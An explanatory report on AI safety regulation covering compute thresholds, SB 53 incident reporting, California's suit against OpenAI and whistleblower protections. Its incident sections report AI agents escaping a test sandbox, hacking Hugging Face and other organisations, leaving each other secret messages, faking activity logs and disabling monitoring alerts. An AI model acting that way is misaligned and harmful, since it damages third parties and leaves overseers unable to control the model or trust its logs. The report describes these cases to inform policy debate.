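The two models are closer in training compute than in parameters, though. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. The formula *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is parameters and *D* is training tokens, gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so a 22-fold difference in parameters becomes a fivefold difference in compute. Both models are also below the EU threshold. The comparison shows that compute ranks models unreliably, but it doesn't show that a small model can match the frontier. Transformer's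 *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that although smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a loose guide to risk, but reply that Hooker misunderstands the threshold's purpose. They argue that it is only a first filter, and that better tests should then determine what precautions a company must take. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they have done any harm.

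They also think the threshold is hard to cheat. A company that cuts training compute to stay below it will normally get a weaker model.

Treating compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that reporting rules cover harmless large models, because the developer of a wrongly included model only has to write some unnecessary reports. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the rules overlook dangerous small models, because a model the filter misses never gets a closer look, and the filter can miss a model in several ways.

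Algorithms improve, so each year a developer can reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Developers can also use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways a capable model could stay below the threshold. A company that made both models would already have reported the large one, but a different company that did the distilling might not report anything to the regulator.

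Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model's abilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. California would count any operations used in fine-tuning, but these may be a small fraction of the total.

Computation used while a model is answering doesn't count towards any threshold. A model can solve harder problems if it works longer on each one, so *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that users could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. This has limits, since a model as old as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. But a legislature can't easily include the extra computation in a threshold, because the amount depends on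 how each customer uses the model.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations and 81 will have passed 10^26. Most of those 81 will no longer be at the frontier. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set each year at a percentile of the models released that year, and would combine several measures of performance into a risk index. A moving threshold would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would also release a model from scrutiny when its rivals grew, even if the model was no safer than before.

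Heim and Koessler are unsure whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time, since better algorithms are a reason to lower it and growing familiarity with large models is a reason to raise it. California's yearly review allows for either change. If developers only have to file paperwork, a threshold that covers too many models is a smaller error than one that covers too few. The case for a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations gets weaker as legislators attach audits and stop orders to it.

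### Compliance costs and smaller firms

Large companies already have lawyers, security staff and testing teams, so critics worry that a reporting duty that is trivial for them will slow start-ups. They also worry that the large companies know this, and Anthropic's support for reporting laws invites that suspicion.

If reporting took ten full-time staff at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's main duties begin. It is also about 4% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the compute used in a training run at the threshold. The same team would cost a company with $20 million in revenue 15% of that revenue, but in California such a company has only the basic duties, however large its model.

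The staffing figure is a guess, and the cost of complying depends on the law. Assessors working permanently on site, as the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers, would cost far more than a quarterly summary. A training run of 10^26 operations will also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. Two more doublings would cut the cost of their $70 million run to less than $18 million by 2028. A law with only a compute threshold, like the EU's, would then cover much smaller companies. Revenue tests exempt those companies, but they also exempt well-funded laboratories with few customers.

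### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, so reporting laws can be challenged under it. The leading example is X Corp. v. Bonta. X, formerly Twitter, sued over a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state opinions on contested political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them.

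Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to give plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. Much of a transparency report consists of such facts, including the release date and the supported languages. An assessment of catastrophic risk is harder to classify because it contains both test results and the company's judgement of what they mean.

In NetChoice v. Bonta, decided in August 2024, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. The businesses would have given those reports to officials without publishing them, so confidentiality alone may not protect California's requirement for internal-risk summaries from a similar ruling.

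Defenders of SB 53 can answer that the statute covers mass death, huge property losses and loss of control over an AI model, and doesn't require companies to give their views on lawful speech. They can also point out that drug makers and airlines routinely report dangers to regulators, and that each company writes its own framework, so the state isn't dictating an opinion. These are decent arguments, strongest for incident reports, which mostly describe what happened.

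In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California disclosure law in court, partly on First Amendment grounds. The law requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. A ruling on training data won't settle how courts should treat the required disclosure of a company's forecasts of catastrophe.

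### Stolen reports and tests that companies avoid

A full set of safety reports would be useful to a spy or a criminal. Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies report cybersecurity information including known vulnerabilities, data-centre locations and evidence that a model can write malware. They accept that a thief could intercept such reports or a recipient could misuse them. They propose sending each kind of report only to an office with the relevant expertise and strong security, and withholding the most sensitive material from everyone else.

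The state laws require much less than that. A summary of a risk assessment need not explain how to reproduce an attack. But each new jurisdiction that requires reports adds another copy, held by an agency that may have little experience guarding secrets. Sending all reports to a single federal agency would reduce the number of copies but make that agency a more attractive target.

Kolt and colleagues point out that a company has a reason not to run a test if it must hand over the results and a plaintiff might later use them in court. SB 53 could create this incentive, since it requires a company to summarise only the assessments it has made. One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that a company can't be held liable because of what it reports. Another is to require the tests themselves, as the EU does. A federal duty of care would make it riskier not to test. According to Reuters' *US Senators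 Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps, and a company with no tests would have little to show.

### State laws and federal preemption

Companies that operate nationally would rather obey one law than fifty. So far the burden is modest, because the California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their text. A developer that has a serious incident can write one report within New York's 72-hour deadline and send it to all three states. The extra work comes from registrations, fees, the Illinois audit and checking small differences in wording. The burden would grow quickly if other states wrote their own laws instead of copying these.

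There is also an argument from principle against states setting these rules. A model trained in California is used in every state, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people who can't vote for it. Defending the country against biological weapons and foreign hackers is the federal government's job, and federal agencies have classified information that a state disaster office lacks.

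Opponents of preemption answer that Congress has had years to pass a reporting law and hasn't. If Congress displaced the state laws before a federal agency had the staff to take over, developers would report to nobody for a time. State laws also put pressure on Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, the AI auditing group, told the Associated Press that these laws were one reason she had become more optimistic about federal legislation.

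Only Congress can settle the dispute over state AI laws. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, but a president's order can't cancel a state statute. In Congress, preempting state laws has been a condition of passing a federal one, and it has been hard to win support for. The June draft would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition to it from industry groups as well as civil society and labour.

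Both camps could accept federal reporting duties, but they disagree about whether states should be allowed to require more. The Associated Press reported on 4 December 2026 that lawmakers had still not agreed.

A federal minimum would leave developers paying to comply with every stricter state law. A federal maximum would preempt those laws, so for anyone who wants strict rules, a weak one would be worse than no federal law because it would remove existing protections. Preemption is therefore hard to judge without knowing what federal duties come with it.

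### Reports that nobody acts on

Some of the sharpest critics of reporting laws want more regulation. They argue that a regulator could receive an alarming report and have no power to stop the model, and that the public, knowing the company files reports, might assume someone had judged the model safe.

The transparency index gives this worry some support, since a published safety test looks more reassuring than it should if no outsider can repeat it. Kolt and colleagues say that an agency receiving reports needs secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and that governments would have to build up this combination.

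Supporters reply that reports have some force even without a power to block. Under SB 53 the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, and supporters expect regulators who have read the reports to write better rules later. Another worry is that legislators who have passed a transparency law will consider the subject closed. California is evidence against this, because the state was proposing compulsory safety standards fourteen months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Congress may not behave the same way, but the worry is a stronger argument against stopping at reports than against requiring them.

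### The voluntary alternative

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an article in the conservative Western Journal, quotes most of the accord's terms.

Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that the models don't hack into systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator must each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board directors receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies will also meet to agree on standards.

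In some respects the accord goes further than the state laws. Only the Illinois act requires an outside audit, and not until 2028. The accord also applies during training, before a model is released. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step" because the leader of every major American laboratory had committed to several layers of review. The signatories promised to carry out the controls whether or not a law required them, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

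Voluntary schemes have advantages, some of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge even though they criticize such schemes. Companies can try different methods, focus on things other than avoiding legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. A voluntary promise also doesn't raise the problem of compelled speech, and it can outlast a legal duty. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day in office, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' 2023 commitments.

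The accord is weak on verification. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal requirements, although Trump considers it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Each auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments mentions publishing them or sending them to the government.

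Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and let the public check them. The accord is more precise than the 2023 promises, because "work with an external auditor" is easier to verify than "empower trust and safety teams". Like those promises, though, it fails to let the public check compliance. It also gives Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, the same duties as companies whose main business is frontier models.

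Politicians who want binding law distrust this approach. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Associated Press that Nvidia's conduct over chips showed why technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves. The administration may still go further. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline is therefore about the beginning of February 2027.

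### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about questions of value, such as how much risk justifies interfering with a company, but much of it is about facts that someone could find out.

One open question is whether mandatory reports contain anything that companies would not have published anyway. Someone with access to the confidential filings would have to compare them with the system cards and blog posts from the same months. California's yearly summary will be too general for this comparison because it won't name companies.

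The threshold debate depends on how long it takes, after a frontier model shows a dangerous ability, for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to gain the same ability. Reports on the largest models give officials time to prepare for the smaller ones if the gap is several years, but little warning if it is a few months.

A count of staff hours and legal fees at a company just above $500 million in revenue would measure the cost of reporting better than any comparison with training budgets. In the dispute over preemption, the useful figure is the share of those hours spent on differences between state laws rather than on work that a single federal law would also require.

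Officials could also check the complaint about false comfort by recording how many reports led them to ask a question, order a test or warn another agency. The accord's signatories could answer their critics by naming their auditors and publishing the auditors' findings.

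## What the first reporting laws have revealed

About six months after California's SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. The state's emergency office concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. The incident reports and internal-risk summaries that SB 53 does require are confidential, so it is hard to tell whether the law has given officials other information they would have lacked.

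### What counts as a critical safety incident

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The text that AGORA reproduces lists four events that qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.
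- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can qualify without physical or financial harm, and this was deliberate. According to a September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) contrasted this with New York's bill at the time, which also covered potential harm. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which also counts theft of a model's weights if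 it damages property.

An incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports too, so the victim of an AI attack could alert the state directly. The emergency office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

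In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents got out onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

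At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His conclusion is easy to understand for three of the four categories. The agents broke into someone else's system, and the published accounts do not describe anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but no one was reported hurt. SB 53 lists a cyberattack without human oversight under catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

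Deception is harder to rule out. The investigators found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 exempts deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, whereas Pho's article describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so a lawyer could argue that the faked logs fall within the definition. She would also have to show that they demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the statute doesn't explain how to measure.

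Snow also spoke roughly two weeks before the investigators published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs. The office sounded no more inclined to require a report in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

A later discovery fits the deception category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's lawyers have since pointed this out. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for tests would not apply. Any incident report that OpenAI filed about them would be confidential.

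The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, explains that three of the bill's four categories of incident require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, deception of the developer and loss of control. The commentary interprets loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, with a report due within 72 hours. Its author, who is not a lawyer, wants Congress to define "loss of control" so that this interpretation is certain.

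Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would also have covered the attack.

### How long the incidents took to come out

Other incidents soon became public. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) says the disclosure came on 30 July and the earliest of the cybersecurity tests took place in April. Meta disclosed a similar case at about the same time. Reuters then linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. California's complaint against OpenAI added a June incident in which the company's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according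 to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

| Incident | Event | Company knew | Company told victim or a government | Public knew | Report required by a frontier AI law in force? | Report required under the FRONTIER Act as introduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, by its own account; irregular activity detected in May | Hugging Face told OpenAI; date any government was told unknown | Attack, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | SB 53: no, according to the state. EU: unclear | Probably |
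| OpenAI: German website | May | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, through Reuters | SB 53: apparently not. EU: unclear | Probably |
| OpenAI: Australian government websites | June | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 November | SB 53: apparently not. EU: unclear | Probably, if the agents were out of control |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | SB 53: apparently not. EU: unclear | Unclear |
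| Meta: outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Between 21 July and 24 August | SB 53: apparently not. EU: unclear | Probably, if the model escaped its test |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the "company knew" column is blank, and those dates matter most because a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident. Without them, nobody can say whether a legal duty would have brought the news out sooner. For Google, even the date of the event is unknown. OpenAI has said that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, but it gave no dates and named no victims.

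In the best-documented case, the attack on Hugging Face, a reporting deadline alone would have changed little. OpenAI says it identified its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and it told the public the next day. A 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and California's 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI was slower to notice the incident than to report it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

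OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, at least six weeks before its models or agents could have finished the attack. If that activity counted as a loss of control, a duty to report such incidents even when they caused no harm could have alerted officials before Hugging Face was hit. The published evidence doesn't settle this, partly because the investigators examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July.

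Anthropic's case shows how much would depend on the wording of a new law. Engadget says the models broke out of their test environments, while Anadolu Agency says Anthropic set up the tests wrongly. A model that attacks a real company because its developer left a connection open may be following its instructions. It would be odd to call that evading control, even though the harm to the company is the same.

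It is still unsettled in Europe which serious incidents developers must report, and how far the duty extends to a model that a company is testing but has not released there. For every case in the table, a company could plausibly argue that it must report the incident or that it need not.

### Incident reports and alleged breaches

The number of incident reports California has received is not publicly known. The first anonymised summary is due from January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had reached the thresholds for an incident report.

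A count of zero would therefore be hard to interpret. It could mean that no qualifying incident had happened, or that companies had decided for themselves that theirs did not qualify. Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

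The best-known allegation that a company broke SB 53 came from a watchdog group outside government. In February 2026 the group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the safeguards applied only to models capable of working autonomously over long periods and that this model was not capable of that (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

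An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the model had completed the company's full testing process, and that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. The company also said it has no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without following its plan or updating it first.

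Outsiders could make the accusation because they could compare OpenAI's framework with what the company published about the model. But the major developers were publishing such frameworks voluntarily before the law required it, according to the legislature's findings in SB 53. The law added a possible penalty for ignoring them. To impose it, the attorney general would have to persuade a court to read the framework differently from OpenAI, on a question that OpenAI says nobody can yet measure well.

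The European record is even harder to assess. The Commission could not fine developers under the AI Act until August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Any request for information it has made since then opens an inquiry but doesn't establish a breach. To judge whether any such requests were worthwhile, one would need to know whether the companies' answers contained anything they had not already published.

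### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his complaint cites two older laws and not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or many people.

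Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and removed their safeguards for testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports further allegations that agents entered government databases containing sensitive health information and compromised OpenAI's internal systems.

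The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The state may count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the fines. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but its penalty clause provides only for money.

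OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state seems to have obtained the number through its investigation, since SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report a loss of control that injured no one.

Even an investigation of OpenAI gave California less information than it wanted. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state's suit accuses the company of stonewalling and describes its answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta's office also said that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

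Other governments also asked questions after the fact. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a group of 15 states was seeking answers from the company, and Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, and would continue to do so. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

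If the suit goes ahead, the state may obtain internal records that it would not have received under SB 53, which gives the emergency office no power to demand documents. In its commentary, the Canary Institute finds the same gap in the FRONTIER Act as introduced. It compares the bill unfavourably with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports and another investigates crashes and can issue subpoenas.

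### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August, three months before the suit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed the bill in 2025 and argued for a national policy instead, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law.

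OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security controls.

The word "could" in the definition would remove the need to prove injury, and the Hugging Face attack would very likely qualify. However, the definition might not cover an agent that defaced a website without exposing anything confidential. The published wording also calls for monitoring but does not mention reports. Unless California made the same incidents reportable, a company could detect more of them without having to tell the state.

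### Were the laws too narrow or unnecessary?

The laws may have failed in 2026 because legislators wrote them too narrowly. State officials said that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and the company responsible then asked for broader rules. ARI quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill he signed "does a little, not enough". A wider definition would not necessarily overwhelm the emergency office, since 80 reports from one of the largest developers would be manageable. But Singer and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent, and they list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early.

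The other reading is that the companies disclosed anyway. OpenAI announced its role one day after it says it identified the agents as its own, then gave outside investigators access and published a technical report. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases soon afterwards. A statutory report to a state office would have been shorter than what OpenAI published, and the public would not have seen it.

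That second reading fits the incidents that companies disclosed but is weaker as a general rule. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in it. Reuters revealed the German case, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI let investigators in, but they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin said their report was good but barely touched on the company's organisational failures.

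Companies' voluntary practices also differ. In a November 2025 survey, before SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that OpenAI had formal response plans for AI safety incidents, but it found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind.

This evidence favors the argument that SB 53 was too narrow, at least as an explanation of why the state received no report on Hugging Face. A broader law still might not have prevented the attack, and officials might not have known what to do with an earlier warning.

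A list of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control would best help decide between the readings if it gave the day the company first saw signs of each one, the day it told anyone outside, and what prompted it to do so. If OpenAI had promptly told the affected organisations about most of them, a new duty would add little. If most came out only after a subpoena or a journalist's call, voluntary disclosure would look much less reliable. Comparable lists from Anthropic, Google and Meta would show whether OpenAI is unusual or has faced more questions.

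New York's law will provide another test from January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline than California's SB 53 but shares much of that law's wording, so it may show whether companies report faster, but not what a broader definition would uncover.

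## What AI whistleblower laws protect and what they leave out

Most US whistleblower laws that cover private companies protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. Many of the dangers that AI researchers worry about involve no illegal act. For example, no federal statute requires an AI company to isolate the computers it uses to test a model's hacking skills, so an engineer who warns an agency about a badly isolated test is not reporting a violation of such a statute.

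Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private companies. It has legislated one industry at a time, including nuclear energy and the airlines (Princeton CITP, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*), and often after a scandal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. AI staff can use these laws only when their concern falls under one of them, for instance if a company has misled its investors about safety.

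### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

The gap drew public attention in 2024 through a dispute over OpenAI's contracts. The company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but that gave employees at other companies no right they could rely on.

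That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. None of the American bills discussed below would protect that kind of public disclosure.

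### Substantial and specific danger

Federal employees already have a form of the protection the signatories lacked. Since 1978, federal law has protected them when they disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken a law.

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit explained the standard in the case of Teresa Chambers, who lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that her force was short of officers. The judges considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 they ruled for Chambers, who had linked thinner patrols on a parkway near Washington to a rise in traffic accidents. Sayidali and colleagues are right that courts have not required a catastrophe before protecting an employee who speaks out.

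The same factors limit what AI staff could safely report. A fault in an environment due to be used for a test next week is a specific danger, but a forecast that some future model will escape human control is easier to dismiss as speculative, however serious the harm would be. An employee worried about such a future would have to connect her concern to a particular model, test or decision at her company, and much of what the 2024 signatories feared was more general.

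### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would apply the danger standard to private companies. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays such a person, so it reaches well beyond AI laboratories. For example, it could protect a nurse who reports a hospital's diagnostic system. Its definition of an AI system excludes common products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

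The bill protects workers who report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker is protected if she reasonably believes that what she reports fits one of these descriptions, even if she turns out to be wrong.

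The danger clause protects employees who disclose a failure to respond to a danger. This is a little narrower than its supporters suggest, since Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting employees who disclose a danger. An engineer whose manager ignored her report of a fault has a clear case. If she instead goes to an agency on the day she finds the fault, the company can argue that it did not fail to respond because it had no chance to. The company could even use the same argument against her first email to her manager. Congress could fix this by protecting disclosures of the danger itself.

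The bill would protect a worker who takes her information to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or a member or committee of Congress. It would also cover reports to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or stop the problem. It would not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, so it would not have protected Kokotajlo for giving an interview.

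Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment, blacklisting and any other discrimination in the terms of someone's work. Because the bill also covers "post-employment" terms, a company that cancelled a former employee's shares after she spoke to Congress would probably be breaking the law.

#### Proof and remedies

A dismissed worker can rarely show what her managers were thinking, so the rules of proof matter. For complaints to the Labor Department, S. 1792 uses the rules from a federal law that protects airline workers. The worker must show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure. In Murray v. UBS (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same test, need not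 prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

A worker must first file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, S. 1792 doesn't say that the burdens of proof from the airline whistleblower law apply in these lawsuits. A court might well apply them anyway, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

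Workers could also miss the time limits. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) contrasts the bill's six-year period favourably with the three years generally allowed under the federal employees' law. But the six years apply to lawsuits, and a worker must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, for which the airline law allows only 90 days. The bill also bars lawsuits filed more than three years after the worker learns, or should have learned, the relevant facts.

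Under the bill, a worker who wins her case gets her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An engineer earning $400,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work could recover $1.2 million in back pay alone, double the $600,000 she lost. The bill doesn't define back pay, so a court would have to decide whether it includes shares, which can be a large part of pay at AI companies. The bill offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reports of securities fraud.

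#### Contracts and trade secrets

A worker could not waive these rights by contract, and a company could not force her into private arbitration before she sought relief. Congress is better placed than the states to ban forced arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally prevents states from banning arbitration clauses.

This would have solved only part of the problem with OpenAI's exit agreements. A former employee who signed one could still have spoken to a regulator or to Congress, because the bill would make a promise not to do so unenforceable. The office of Sen. Grassley, one of the bill's sponsors, complains in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures to the federal government. But OpenAI could still have asked the employee not to criticise it in public, and might still have made her shares depend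 on her signature.

S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act", so it might not cover a whistleblower who hands over confidential documents. A federal trade-secrets law gives people immunity when they disclose a secret to an official in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who handed over test logs to prove a legal but dangerous practice might fall outside that immunity. Her lawyer would argue that the immunity applies because S. 1792 calls a failure to respond to danger an "AI violation", but the bill doesn't explicitly say that this counts as a violation of law under the trade-secrets law.

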